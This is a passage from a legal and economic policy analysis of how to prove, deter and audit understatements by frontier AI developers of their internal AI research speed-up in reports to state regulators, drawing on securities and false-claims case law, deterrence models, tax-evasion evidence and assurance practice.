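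Liability is difficult to decide when no single employee knew enough to recognize that the report was false. For example, an analyst may have estimated the speed-up at 3 without seeing the government report, while the person who wrote the report did not know about the estimate. Some prosecutors have argued that the combined knowledge of a company's employees counts as the company's knowledge.

Prosecutors won a conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the bank's employees knew, and the appeals court approved. But the appeals court also pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duty, so the case doesn't establish that a company can be guilty when all its employees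 are innocent.

Later courts have been more sceptical, especially where the offence requires intent to deceive. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for payment, an appeals court refused to let the government prove knowledge by combining what separate employees knew. A prosecutor bringing a charge under section 1001 would be wise to find at least one person who knew the reported figure was false.

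A company can't safely avoid liability by keeping the people responsible for a report from learning that it is false. Courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A head of research who suspected that the planning team had a higher estimate and told them not to send it to her would risk conviction.

State law can make it harder to convict a company. In New York, a company is guilty of most felonies only if its board or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. It is guilty of a misdemeanour if any employee committed the offence while acting for the company. The first-degree filing offence is a felony and the second-degree offence is a misdemeanour, so the second-degree charge would be much easier to prove against a large developer.

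### A report of 1.5 and a memorandum of 3

Suppose a large frontier developer writes in a quarterly summary to Cal OES, "Our AI systems make our research about 1.5 times as fast, so we consider the risk of losing oversight low." The head of research approved the sentence by email, and nobody swore to it. Three weeks earlier, in a memo to her and the chief executive, an analyst had put the speed-up at 3 times and used that figure to justify a larger computing budget.

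The elements of section 1001 would apply as follows:

| Element | What the prosecutor has | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The summary and the approving email | Nothing |
| Falsity | A memorandum with twice the reported figure | That both figures describe the same quantity, period and staff, and that 1.5 was untrue on that basis |
| Materiality | The company used the figure to support a claim of low risk | That it could have influenced a decision at Cal OES, which has no duty to review the summaries |
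| Knowledge and wilfulness | The memorandum was addressed to the head of research | That she read it, understood that 1.5 was false, and knew it was unlawful to report it |
| Federal jurisdiction | Nothing | That a federal body had authority over the matter |

The federal charge would almost certainly fail for lack of jurisdiction. A California prosecutor could try a charge under section 115, but would still have to prove that the report was false and that the defendant knew it.

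Falsity is the harder of the two to prove. The memorandum shows that somebody at the company believed a higher figure, but not that the figure was right. An estimate is also partly an opinion, so the prosecutor may have to show that the head of research didn't believe 1.5 herself. A reply from her such as "3 is right, but give the state the survey number" would be strong evidence of that. If she had instead replied that the memorandum double-counted its gains, the prosecution would probably fail.

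The outcome also depends on small differences in wording. If the real figure was 3, a summary that gave the figure as "at least 1.5", or that accurately reported a staff survey with a median of 1.5, would still be literally true, so either would be a weak basis for a criminal case.

The prosecutor would have an easier case if the head of research had also been required to certify that the report disclosed the company's other estimates. The main dispute would then be whether she knew about the memorandum when she signed.

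## Certifying an uncertain estimate

A developer can report the wrong research speed-up without lying, because nobody can observe how fast its research would have gone without AI. It can also mislead a regulator with a figure that no court could prove false. A signature on the report solves neither problem, and the signer's legal position depends on what went wrong:

- Wrong measurement. An analyst accidentally omits several weeks of usage logs, and the company reports 1.3 when the full logs would have given 1.6.
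- Insincere opinion. The head of research writes "we estimate 1.3" but privately thinks the speed-up is closer to 2.
- Undisclosed contrary facts. She believes the figure of 1.3, but doesn't mention that the planning team arrived at 2.5 or that the trial behind her figure excluded the company's strongest model.
- Failed forecast. The company predicts in January that the speed-up will stay below 1.5 until the summer, and a new model raises it to 2 in April.

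American courts and Congress have developed rules for certifying uncertain estimates, mostly in disputes over shares and medical bills. Few of these rules apply directly to an internal-use summary, but they help predict how a court would read the good-faith exceptions in the state AI laws.

### Sincere opinions that mislead

The leading case on statements of opinion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. A company files this document before it sells shares to the public. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933,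 which makes a company liable for untrue statements of fact and misleading omissions in a registration statement, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion uses the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor launched a sharper one a month earlier, the executive has made an untrue statement of fact, even if she didn't know about it. If she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, her statement is true as long as she believes it. By the same logic, "our research is 1.3 times as fast" could be an untrue statement of fact, while "we estimate that it is 1.3 times as fast" is an opinion.

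A company that writes "we estimate" is still liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it supports the opinion with a false fact, such as a trial that never took place. Even a sincere opinion can mislead by omission. For example, when a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors expect it to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. If it never asked a lawyer, or its lawyers disagreed, it may mislead investors by not saying so.

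A company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. Kagan imagined a practice that six senior lawyers had approved and one junior lawyer had questioned. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if he turned out to be right. She added that people assume a specific figure rests on more investigation than a general statement does. A developer that reports "1.34" therefore implies more careful measurement than one that reports "a modest speed-up".

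Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with parts of the ruling, but objected that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. In his view, a research head who sincerely thought her trial was adequate would not have misled anyone about it, even if it was poor. The majority disagreed, because investors who can't check the facts will assume that a company with special knowledge has facts to justify its opinion. The majority's view suits AI reporting better, since Cal OES receives neither the logs nor the trial results and has to assume that the company looked at them properly.

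### What the signer believed

A signer could also argue that "research speed-up" is ambiguous, and that a reasonable person might understand it in a way that makes 1.3 correct. Two pharmacy operators, SuperValu and Safeway, tried a similar defence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). They often had to report their "usual and customary" prices when they billed government health programmes. The people suing them alleged that they reported full retail prices even though many customers paid much less.

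The lower courts ruled for the companies because their reading of "usual and customary" was objectively reasonable, whether or not they had believed it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money, depends on what the company believed when it submitted the claim. A company acts "knowingly" if it knows that the claim is false, or if it is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and either avoids checking or submits it anyway. An honest mistake about an ambiguous phrase can still be a defence, but the company can't rely on an excuse it thought of afterwards.

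The full opinion, which the United States attached to its *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) in a case involving the health insurer Cigna, compares the phrase to a road sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver might not know what that means. But if a police officer has told him that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, he can hardly argue later that someone else might have read the sign as allowing 80. An AI developer would be in a similar position if the regulator had told it how to measure the speed-up. Cigna had argued that the requirements for attesting to its data were ambiguous, and the government told the court that this was no longer a sufficient defence.

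The ruling may also help some defendants. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) points out that the Court described reckless people as conscious of the risk that their claims are false. A chief executive who never suspected that the figure was too low might escape liability, even if the warning signs were obvious. The Court left open whether failing to notice an obvious risk could also count as recklessness.

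### Two protections for forecasts

Congress gave listed companies special protection for forecasts in 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can defeat a private investor's claim in either of two ways:

- Warnings. The company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about important factors that could make the results differ.
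- Lack of knowledge. The investor fails to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement while actually knowing that it was false or misleading.

Because the word "or" separates these two routes, many courts hold that good warnings can protect even a forecast that the company knew was false. Others doubt that Congress wanted to protect liars. Horwich's *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* examines whether actual knowledge that a forecast is false should rule out the defence based on warnings.

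The safe harbour protects only forecasts, so it wouldn't cover a claim about the current speed-up. However, its definition of a forecast includes projections of capital spending and the assumptions behind them. A company that plans to spend billions on computing power because it expects research to be 2.5 times as fast next year could probably claim protection for that expectation. The safe harbour wouldn't require the company to update the forecast if a new model made it obsolete.

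The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't cover forecasts in Anthropic's listing document. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbour for later forecasts, but only against private investors, not the SEC.

| Rule | Where it applies directly | Relevance to an internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| *Omnicare* | Registration statements; appeals courts have extended it to other securities fraud claims | By analogy, to decide whether an estimate is misleading |
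| *SuperValu* | Claims for federal money | By analogy, to decide whether the company acted in good faith |
| Forward-looking safe harbour | Private securities suits over listed companies' forecasts | None, unless a legislature copies it |
| State good-faith exceptions | Statements covered by the California, New York and Illinois bans | Direct |

### Reporting 1.3 when the estimates reach 2.5

Suppose a developer has four estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. A trial in March with an older AI model gave 1.3, a calculation from usage logs gave 1.7, the planning team's model gave 2.1, and a staff survey gave 2.5. In its autumn summary to Cal OES, the developer writes, "We estimate that AI makes our research 1.3 times as fast, so we consider the risk of losing oversight low." It does not mention the other estimates.

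The figure supports a claim about catastrophic risk, so the ban very likely covers it. The sentence may also be misleading even if the head of research believes it, because a reader would assume that 1.3 reflects all the company's evidence. To use the exception, the company must have acted reasonably and in good faith. Her emails and notes from the time would be the best evidence of good faith. Whether a court would find that the company acted reasonably is harder to predict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures, so a court would have no official method to compare with the company's.

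These facts would count most strongly against the company:

- The head of research chose the trial only after seeing all four results.
- The trial excluded a model that staff now use for much of their research.
- An engineer warned her in writing that the result was out of date, and she did nothing about it.
- The previous summary used the log calculation, and the company switched methods without saying so.
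- The company gave investors the figure of 2.5 in the same month.

The company would also have to explain why it used 2.1 in its computing budget, but using that figure wouldn't settle the matter. A careful company might buy enough computing power for an optimistic case it considers unlikely.

The company could defend 1.3 more easily if it had chosen the trial before any results were in, on the grounds that random assignment avoids some of the errors in surveys. It would also help if the company had found that the log calculation counted abandoned experiments as progress and that the planning team had relied on the same survey. The remaining estimates would then be closer to the doubts of Kagan's junior lawyer, and the company could reasonably give them little weight. But the trial would still need to cover the models that staff were using when the company filed the summary.

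If the company picks the lowest estimate, it will understate the speed-up on average, even if every analyst does honest work. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.9, and four independent methods give estimates that are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the four will be about 1.03 standard deviations below the true value on average, so the company would report an average of 1.9 − 1.03 × 0.5, or about 1.4.

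Reporting 1.3 without qualification would therefore probably be unreasonable if the head of research knew about the other estimates and had no recorded reason to reject them. Disclosing those estimates in one more sentence would make the report much safer. The first ruling on this point could have wide influence, because a California judgment, though not binding in New York or Illinois, might persuade a court there.

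### How California protects climate estimates

California has already had to decide how to treat figures that companies can't measure directly. SB 253, a 2023 climate disclosure law, requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. From 2027, they must also report scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and other sources they don't own or control. A carmaker, for example, has to estimate the emissions from making the steel it buys and from the petrol its customers burn.

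Under SB 253, the state can't impose an administrative penalty for a scope 3 misstatement if the company had a reasonable basis for it and disclosed it in good faith. This protection has no end date. Between 2027 and 2030, the state can penalise companies over scope 3 only for failing to file, so even a dishonest estimate carries no penalty under SB 253, although other laws may still apply.

SB 253's protection for uncertain estimates is a useful model for AI in some respects. It covers only the most uncertain figures, so a company can't use it to excuse mistakes about emissions from its own factories. The law also requires companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that lets them use industry averages where they lack better data, so a regulator can compare an estimate with a published method. AI developers have no equivalent standard for estimating the research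 speed-up, so whether an estimate is "reasonable" is much more open to argument.

The temporary protection would be far too long for AI. Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew so quickly in 2026 that a state that waited four years to penalise false figures could miss the most important period. A single year of penalising only missing reports seems more sensible, because companies could test their methods while the state collected its first figures.

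### Four ways to draft the requirement

Legislators or regulators could reduce the uncertainty by changing what a developer must certify. The table shows how four options would apply to the developer that reported 1.3.

| Requirement | What Cal OES would learn | What would make the certificate false | How the company could still understate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the method and records | The figure came from a March trial with an older model | Records that contradict the description | Choose a poor method and describe it accurately |
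| Report a range with every internal estimate | Other methods gave 1.7, 2.1 and 2.5 | Leaving out an estimate | Avoid making estimates, or bury the best one among dozens |
| Fix the metric in advance | The result of the agreed method, whether high or low | An undisclosed departure from the method | Lobby for a metric that gives low results |
| Give reasons for any change of method | The company used its logs last time and got a higher figure | A false reason | Start with the favourable method and keep it |

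Requiring signers to report every internal estimate would do the most to correct this report, because it is much easier to prove that a signer left out the 2.5 estimate than to prove that the 1.3 estimate is false. The rule should cover only estimates with some formal use, since nobody should have to collect every informal guess an engineer makes.

Fixing the metric would make reports easier to compare over time, but a bad metric could remain in place for years. This option works best for quantities a company can calculate from its own records, because a signer could certify those much like ordinary accounting figures. One example is the use of computing power, which Chan and colleagues want reported in confidence.

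Of the four requirements, certifying only the method and records offers the weakest protection against a developer deliberately choosing a method to get the estimate it wants. It is still worth including because the other three depend on accurate records. The best solution would combine all four and fix the metric for at least a year.

The developer could then write something like this:

> We estimate that our research went about 1.8 times as fast from July to September as it would have without AI. Four methods gave results from 1.3 to 2.5. The lowest comes from a trial in March that excluded our current model, and the highest is the median answer in a staff survey. We used an estimate of 2.1 to plan our computing budget.

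The first sentence is an opinion, and the rest state facts that an investigator could check and that readers can use to judge how much confidence to place in the 1.8.

The range from 1.3 to 2.5 doesn't measure how likely the true value is to fall within it, because all four methods could share the same error. A form could therefore include a separate field for an interval that the company thinks has, for example, an 80% chance of containing the true value. Nobody could check a single interval directly, but if better estimates repeatedly fell above the company's intervals, the regulator would have reason to doubt the company's methods.

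### Vague reports or deliberate ignorance

Companies often argue that strict liability for estimates makes reports vague. Omnicare told the Supreme Court that many companies would stop disclosing opinions if they could be liable for sincere ones. The majority saw no evidence of this. It said that companies selling shares have strong reasons to say good things about themselves, and that they can avoid liability by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. Scalia objected that "I believe" already expresses uncertainty, and asked whether a company would now have to write "In my highly tentative estimation".

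The majority's answer is much less reassuring for AI reports, because a developer has nothing to sell to Cal OES and can leave the speed-up out of its summary. If California removed the good-faith exception and changed nothing else, many developers would probably omit the speed-up. Requiring a figure would prevent this, but strict liability could still lead companies to report ranges too wide to be useful.

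Safe harbours carry the opposite risk, because they can reward a company for not looking for problems. If AI reporting law copied the forward-looking safe harbour's knowledge test, a developer would be protected as long as the executives who approved its summary never heard about the 2.5, no matter how many engineers knew. The standard in *SuperValu* is better because it covers people who suspect a problem and avoid confirming it, but an executive who never suspected anything might still escape liability.

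The state exceptions handle this problem better than either federal rule. They require a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, so a court could hold that signing a speed-up figure without asking the planning team for its estimate was unreasonable. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding that an estimate is reasonable only if the company searched for its other estimates and disclosed them. A developer that never searched would then have no protection, but one that found and reported the 2.5 estimate would keep its protection even if later evidence pointed to 3.

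## When penalties deter understatement

Clear definitions and specific certificates make a false report easier to prove, but a developer may still file one if it expects to gain more than it will lose in penalties. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) models people as committing an offence when they expect it to leave them better off than any other use of their time and money. A government can deter them by raising the chance of conviction or the size of the punishment.

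### The deterrence condition

Suppose a company cares only about its average outcome, so that a 1% chance of losing $100 million bothers it exactly as much as a certain loss of $1 million. A fine then deters it if

p × F > G,

where p is the probability that the company has to pay, F is the fine and G is what it gains from the offence.

For a false report, p has two parts. Someone has to detect the understatement, with probability d, and the enforcer then has to prove whatever the law requires about the company's state of mind, with probability q. The condition becomes

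d × q × F > G.

The value of q would be much lower for a prosecutor using section 1001, who has to prove a knowing and wilful lie, than for an Attorney General suing under the state AI laws.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $50 billion and would gain $100 million by understating its research speed-up, perhaps because it would avoid supervision that delays its next model. The chance of detection is 0.3 and the chance of proof after detection is 0.2, so p is 0.06.

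With California's maximum of $1 million for a violation, the expected fine is $60,000, a tiny fraction of the gain. With the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion and the expected fine is $90 million, still slightly less than the gain. The expected fine would exceed the gain only if the fine itself were more than about $1.67 billion, or 3.3% of revenue.

Better detection could make the turnover-based fine large enough to deter understatement. If d rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the expected fine would be $120 million. A $1 million fine, however, would cost the company only 1% of what it gained, even with perfect detection and certain proof. A court could count several violations, but the most aggressive count of four summaries would bring the total fine to $58 million and the expected fine to only about $3.5 million.

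How a regulator detects an understatement also affects what it can prove. An internal memo with a higher figure helps with both detection and proof, but an outside audit that arrives at a higher figure is weak evidence of what the company believed. Suppose new audits raise the chance of detection, d, from 0.3 to 0.9, but the enforcer can prove its case in only 5% of the additional detections. Tripling detection then raises the chance of a fine by only half, from 0.06 to 0.09.

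### When the audit can be wrong

Auditors, like developers, can only estimate a speed-up. Suppose the true speed-up is 2.0, and auditors' estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The regulator challenges a report if the audit exceeds it by more than 0.6. It would wrongly challenge an honest report of 2.0 only if the auditor's estimate were above 2.6, which happens about 2% of the time. If the developer reports 1.6, the regulator catches the understatement whenever the estimate is above 2.2, which happens about 25% of the time.

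| Reported speed-up (true value 2.0) | Chance of a challenge if the gap must exceed 0.6 | Chance if the gap must exceed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 16% |
| 1.8 | 9% | 37% |
| 1.6 | 25% | 63% |
| 1.3 | 63% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 91% | 99% |

These percentages assume that an auditor examines every report. If auditors examined a random third of them, they would catch a report of 1.0 about 30% of the time, which is the detection rate in the fines example.

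An error of 0.3 may also be too small. It implies that 95% of audits would fall between about 1.4 and 2.6. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, a related quantity, was wider.

Small understatements go unpunished partly because they look like measurement error. They are also harder to prove, since a company can explain a gap of 0.2 more easily than a gap of 1. Suppose the true figure is 2.0, and a developer gains $20 million by reporting 1.8 or $100 million by reporting 1.0. The enforcer can prove the smaller understatement 5% of the time and the larger one 20% of the time. With a 3% fine and an audit of every report, the expected fine is about $7 million for reporting 1.8 and $273 million for reporting 1.0. The company would do best to report 1.8, for an expected net gain of about $13 million.

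It may be sensible to tolerate this. *Fraud Power Laws*, a theoretical paper on accounting fraud, models managers who learn how good their monitor is. Each time a manager gets away with a fraud, he becomes more confident that the monitor is weak, and his next fraud is larger. Ignoring frauds below a materiality threshold and steeply punishing those above it can prevent the large ones. A developer that files every quarter has many chances to learn this way.

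The tolerance becomes dangerous if an important duty starts at a particular figure. If stricter supervision began at a speed-up of 2, a developer could avoid all of it by reporting 1.9, and an audit would almost never expose the difference. Duties that increase gradually with the speed-up would give a developer less reason to understate it slightly.

The regulator could instead use a stricter trigger of 0.3, which would catch a report of 1.6 about 63% of the time. But if an honest developer files four reports a year and the auditor's errors are independent, its chance of at least one wrongful challenge in a year would rise from about 9% to 50%. Each challenge would take up lawyers' and research staff's time, even if the developer won. To get its risk for each report back down to 2%, the developer would have to report 2.3, which is higher than the figure it believes is correct.

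Honest developers also make errors. If a developer's estimate has the same standard deviation as the auditor's and the two errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful challenge under the looser trigger is about 8% rather than 2%.

More accurate audits would help both sides. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a trigger of 0.3, the regulator would still wrongly challenge 2% of reports that give the true value, and it would catch a report of 1.6 about 75% of the time. Averaging four independent estimates would halve the standard deviation to 0.15.

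### Which reports to check

Good audits are expensive, so a regulator must decide where to use them. Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied people who want to share risks when each person's income is private unless someone pays to verify it. They agree in advance which reports will lead to verification and what each person will then owe.

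An ordinary loan is a simple example. A borrower whose business does well repays a fixed sum, so the lender has no reason to check exactly how well it did. If the borrower claims to be unable to pay, the lender pays for an investigation and takes whatever the business has. The borrower can't gain by lying, because the repayment is the same for every good result and claiming a bad one leads to a check.

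An AI regulator could copy this arrangement. Developers that reported a speed-up of 2 or more would all accept the same strict supervision, and the regulator would not audit the exact figure. Developers that reported less would have to open their records to an audit. A company with a speed-up of 2.5 would gain nothing by reporting 2.1, and it would face an audit if it reported 1.5. The regulator would therefore examine low reports most closely, even though high ones might seem more urgent.

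The arrangement has two weaknesses for AI. It leaves high reports unchecked, so it can deter a developer from understating its speed-up to avoid supervision, but not from overstating it to win support for regulation. Townsend's model also assumes that verification reveals the truth, and no audit of a speed-up can do that. The audit would be more useful for checking facts that records can establish, such as which models staff used and how much computing power went to AI agents.

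The small number of companies makes verification easier. A tax agency has to choose which of millions of returns to examine, but there are only a handful of large frontier developers, so a state could examine each of them every year. If each examination cost $5 million, examining six developers would cost $30 million. New York already makes large developers share its office's running costs, so taxpayers would not necessarily have to pay.

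### Limits on larger fines

If offenders respond only to the expected fine, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and fining them more. For the invented developer, a detection rate of 0.03 and a fine of $15 billion would produce the same expected fine as a detection rate of 0.3 and a fine of $1.5 billion. Becker derived this result and also gave reasons to doubt that it holds in practice.

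Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Becker notes that death was once the penalty under English law for fairly minor crimes, but courts seldom imposed it. A court might likewise interpret the good-faith exception generously if a single disputed estimate could cost a company billions. If a regulator tripled the maximum fine to $4.5 billion and the chance of proof fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected fine would drop from $90 million to $67.5 million.

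Large fines also make it more costly when a court wrongly punishes an honest developer. In a later lecture, Becker said the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. Suppose an honest developer whose report is challenged has a 5% chance of losing in court. With a $1.5 billion fine, its expected loss on each report is about $1.7 million under the looser trigger and $12 million under the stricter one.

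The fine should also rise with the size of the understatement and the harm it could cause. Stigler (1974) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if a thief faces the same punishment for stealing a little as for stealing a lot, he might as well steal a lot. Similarly, a flat 3% fine for every false report would give a developer that had already decided to understate no reason to understate by less.

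Some companies could not pay a very large fine. A start-up with $200 million in the bank would lose the same amount from a $1 billion fine as from a $10 billion one, since either would bankrupt it.

Some evidence suggests that detection matters more than severity. Becker cites statistical comparisons of American states for seven serious crimes. A percentage increase in the chance of conviction was usually associated with a larger fall in crime than an equal percentage increase in punishment. In his model, this means that the offenders like risk, because people who dislike it would respond more to severity. We can't infer much about AI companies from these crimes, but a developer that has bet everything on reaching powerful AI first may also be fairly tolerant of risk.

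### Evidence from tax returns and company accounts

Tax agencies can study false reporting much better than AI regulators can, because they receive large numbers of returns and can audit a random sample. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

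Evasion was close to zero on income that employers, banks or others also reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. They had no effect on how much people declared of the income that others also reported, presumably because people had hardly been hiding any.

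The Danish data also show how evasion changes when a higher tax rate increases the gain from hiding income. Higher rates did increase evasion, but the effect was small compared with their effect on legal tax avoidance. An AI developer has similar legal options, such as choosing a favourable definition of research, so it may respond to the threat of a fine by switching from false reporting to these legal methods.

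American figures show a similar pattern. The IRS, the US tax agency, estimates how much income people misreport according to what it learns from others:

| What the tax agency receives from others | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial reports, and tax withheld from the payment, as with wages | 1% |
| Substantial reports, but no tax withheld | 6% |
| Few or no reports, as with many sole traders | 55% |

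A lack of outside reports explains only part of the 55%. Sole traders differ from employees in other ways, and some make honest mistakes with complicated accounts. The figures are also old, since even the IRS projections for 2022 rest largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The Danish experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the authority chose at random whom to audit and whom to warn.

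An internal-use summary is most like a sole trader's tax return, since nobody else sends the state a matching figure. Cloud providers and chip suppliers could report how much computing power they sold to a developer, and investors could provide the forecasts they received. These reports would make parts of the summary harder to falsify. They would help less with the speed-up, because no outside party observes it the way an employer observes a salary.

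The more useful Danish finding for AI is that a real prospect of an audit changes what people report when they alone hold the information. The percentages don't apply to AI developers, because taxpayers usually owe a definite amount. They are also averages over thousands of people, so they can't predict what one of six companies would do after receiving a letter.

Company accounts are closer to AI reporting, but researchers can't observe the frauds that nobody catches, as Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023). *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates these frauds using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's other clients far more closely than usual.

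Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that began before the scandal, which the extra scrutiny could expose but could not have deterred. They compared how often such frauds came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then dividing the rate at other companies by the rate at those clients gives the share of frauds that is normally detected.

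Their best estimate of the detection rate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The true rate is probably lower, because some frauds will have escaped even intense scrutiny. Estimates vary with the kind of misconduct, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action.

The detection rate can be used to estimate how common fraud is. If 3% of companies commit a fraud that is eventually caught, and a third of all frauds are caught, then about 9% of companies commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

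They use "fraud" loosely, because the companies in these cases settled before a court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. Their estimate therefore gives a rough value for d but not for q. The 0.2 in the invented example is a guess, and it could easily be too high for a disputed estimate.

A detection rate of 0.3 is probably too high for a confidential AI summary as well. Large listed companies have auditors, analysts, short sellers who profit from exposing them, and lawyers looking for shareholders to represent. None of them can read a summary submitted to Cal OES. AI is also booming, and Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that companies start more frauds in booms, when monitoring is weaker and managers gain more from cheating. On the other hand, journalists and rivals watch the few leading AI developers very closely, and an unhappy researcher might talk.

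### Penalties for people instead of companies

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but managers decide what to report. As Dyck and colleagues point out, managers who own little of a company may commit fraud to enrich themselves even when the fraud costs the company more than it brings in. A fine large enough to deter the company may therefore fail to deter the manager who signs the report.

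Suppose the head of research will receive a $1 million bonus if the next model comes out on time, and an honest report would delay it. The company pays any fine, so she risks little by understating. Now suppose the law bars anyone who knowingly signs a false report from senior jobs in AI for five years, which would cost her $20 million in pay. With the same 0.06 chance of a sanction, her expected loss is $1.2 million, more than the bonus.

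The ban would cost her only a fifth of the company's $100 million gain. But it could deter her where a fine on the company would not, because it only has to outweigh what she personally gets from the false report. An executive also has to serve a prison sentence herself, whereas the company can reimburse her for a fine unless the law forbids it.

These advantages depend on proving a case against a particular person, which is often harder than proving one against a company. If the chance of proof fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected cost of the ban would be $600,000, and the head of research would do better to take the bonus. Signed exceptions and a duty to list other estimates could raise that chance and make individual penalties much more effective.

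Founders are harder to deter because they own so much of the company. A founder with 5% of the shares would receive $5 million of the company's $100 million gain, so a ban would have to cost him more than about $83 million to deter him. Executives may also understate for reasons other than money. One who believes a delay would give a reckless competitor the lead might accept the risk of a ban.

Becker points out that imprisonment harms the prisoner and also makes the public pay for guards and buildings, while a fine mostly transfers money. Prison therefore makes most sense for deliberate and serious lies. Bans and the repayment of bonuses suit a wider range of cases. SB 53 does not provide for prison, bans or the repayment of bonuses.

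### Costs besides the fine

A company that misleads a regulator may lose much more than the fine. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that exposure of a fraud reduces a company's share value by 25%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, that would be a loss of $375 billion. A 1% chance of such a loss is an expected loss of $3.75 billion, far more than the $100 million gain.

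But this figure comes mostly from companies that had misled their investors. When their frauds came to light, shareholders learned that the business was worse than they had thought. If a developer reported a speed-up of 1.3 to the state and the true value turned out to be 3, shareholders would learn that its research was going better than it had reported. Its share price might fall because of lawsuits or doubts about the managers, but it could also rise.

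Customers might react more strongly. Banks and hospitals that rely on a developer's safety claims could wonder what else it had misreported. A government could also refuse to buy from the developer, which would matter to one with large defence or civil contracts. But there are so few leading developers that a government that excluded one might have to accept a weaker model, and the developer would know this. Customers also can't react to a false statement in a confidential summary unless the state sues or publishes its findings.

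Stricter supervision seems the most promising additional deterrent, because a regulator could impose it without proving what anyone knew. If an audit found a large unexplained gap, the regulator could require monthly reports, direct access to usage logs or an examiner inside the company. These measures would be justified even after an honest mistake, since the company's figures would have proved unreliable.

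Suppose the $50 billion developer in the example would be caught early enough to face the supervision it tried to avoid. It then keeps its $100 million only if nobody detects the understatement, so its expected gain falls to $70 million. The 3% fine, which averages $90 million after accounting for the chance of detection, is now large enough to deter the understatement.

With California's $1 million cap, the fine still makes almost no difference. But if detection also led to further supervision that cost the company more than about $233 million, the expected cost would exceed the remaining $70 million even without a fine. A fine that required proof would have to exceed about $1.17 billion to have the same effect.

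Such supervision would need a clear legal basis, which SB 53 does not provide. It should also end once the developer has explained the gap or corrected its method, because the regulator will sometimes impose it on an honest developer after an unlucky audit. Without that limit, the honest developer could be burdened as heavily as one that lied.

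## Independent assurance of reported figures

Audits make it more likely that a regulator will detect an understatement, but only if the auditors can see the right records and have a reason to report what they find. Such audits, which accountants call assurance engagements, are routine for company accounts and industrial emissions but still rare for AI developers' risk reports. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and outside evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

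### How an auditor reaches a conclusion

Suppose a gas-fired power station reports that it emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, and an outside verifier examines the claim. Her work has five parts:

- Criteria. She needs rules for what the station should have counted. Its monitoring plan might tell it to multiply the gas it burned by a standard factor.
- Evidence. She compares the station's gas records with the supplier's invoices, inspects the meters and talks to the staff who read them.
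- Sampling. She can't check everything, so she picks 60 of the year's 365 daily logs at random. If those entries are 2% too low on average, she estimates that the annual total is about 2,000 tonnes too low.
- Materiality. She has decided in advance how large an error would matter to people who use the report. With a threshold of 5%, or 5,000 tonnes, this error is not material, though she would still ask the station to correct it.
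- Conclusion. She states in writing whether the figure is free of material error.

An auditor words her conclusion according to how much she has tested. With reasonable assurance, she states that in her opinion the figure is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, she relies more on questions and plausibility checks, and states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest a material error. Readers can easily mistake the weaker statement for the stronger one, but the auditor may have noticed nothing because she did little testing.

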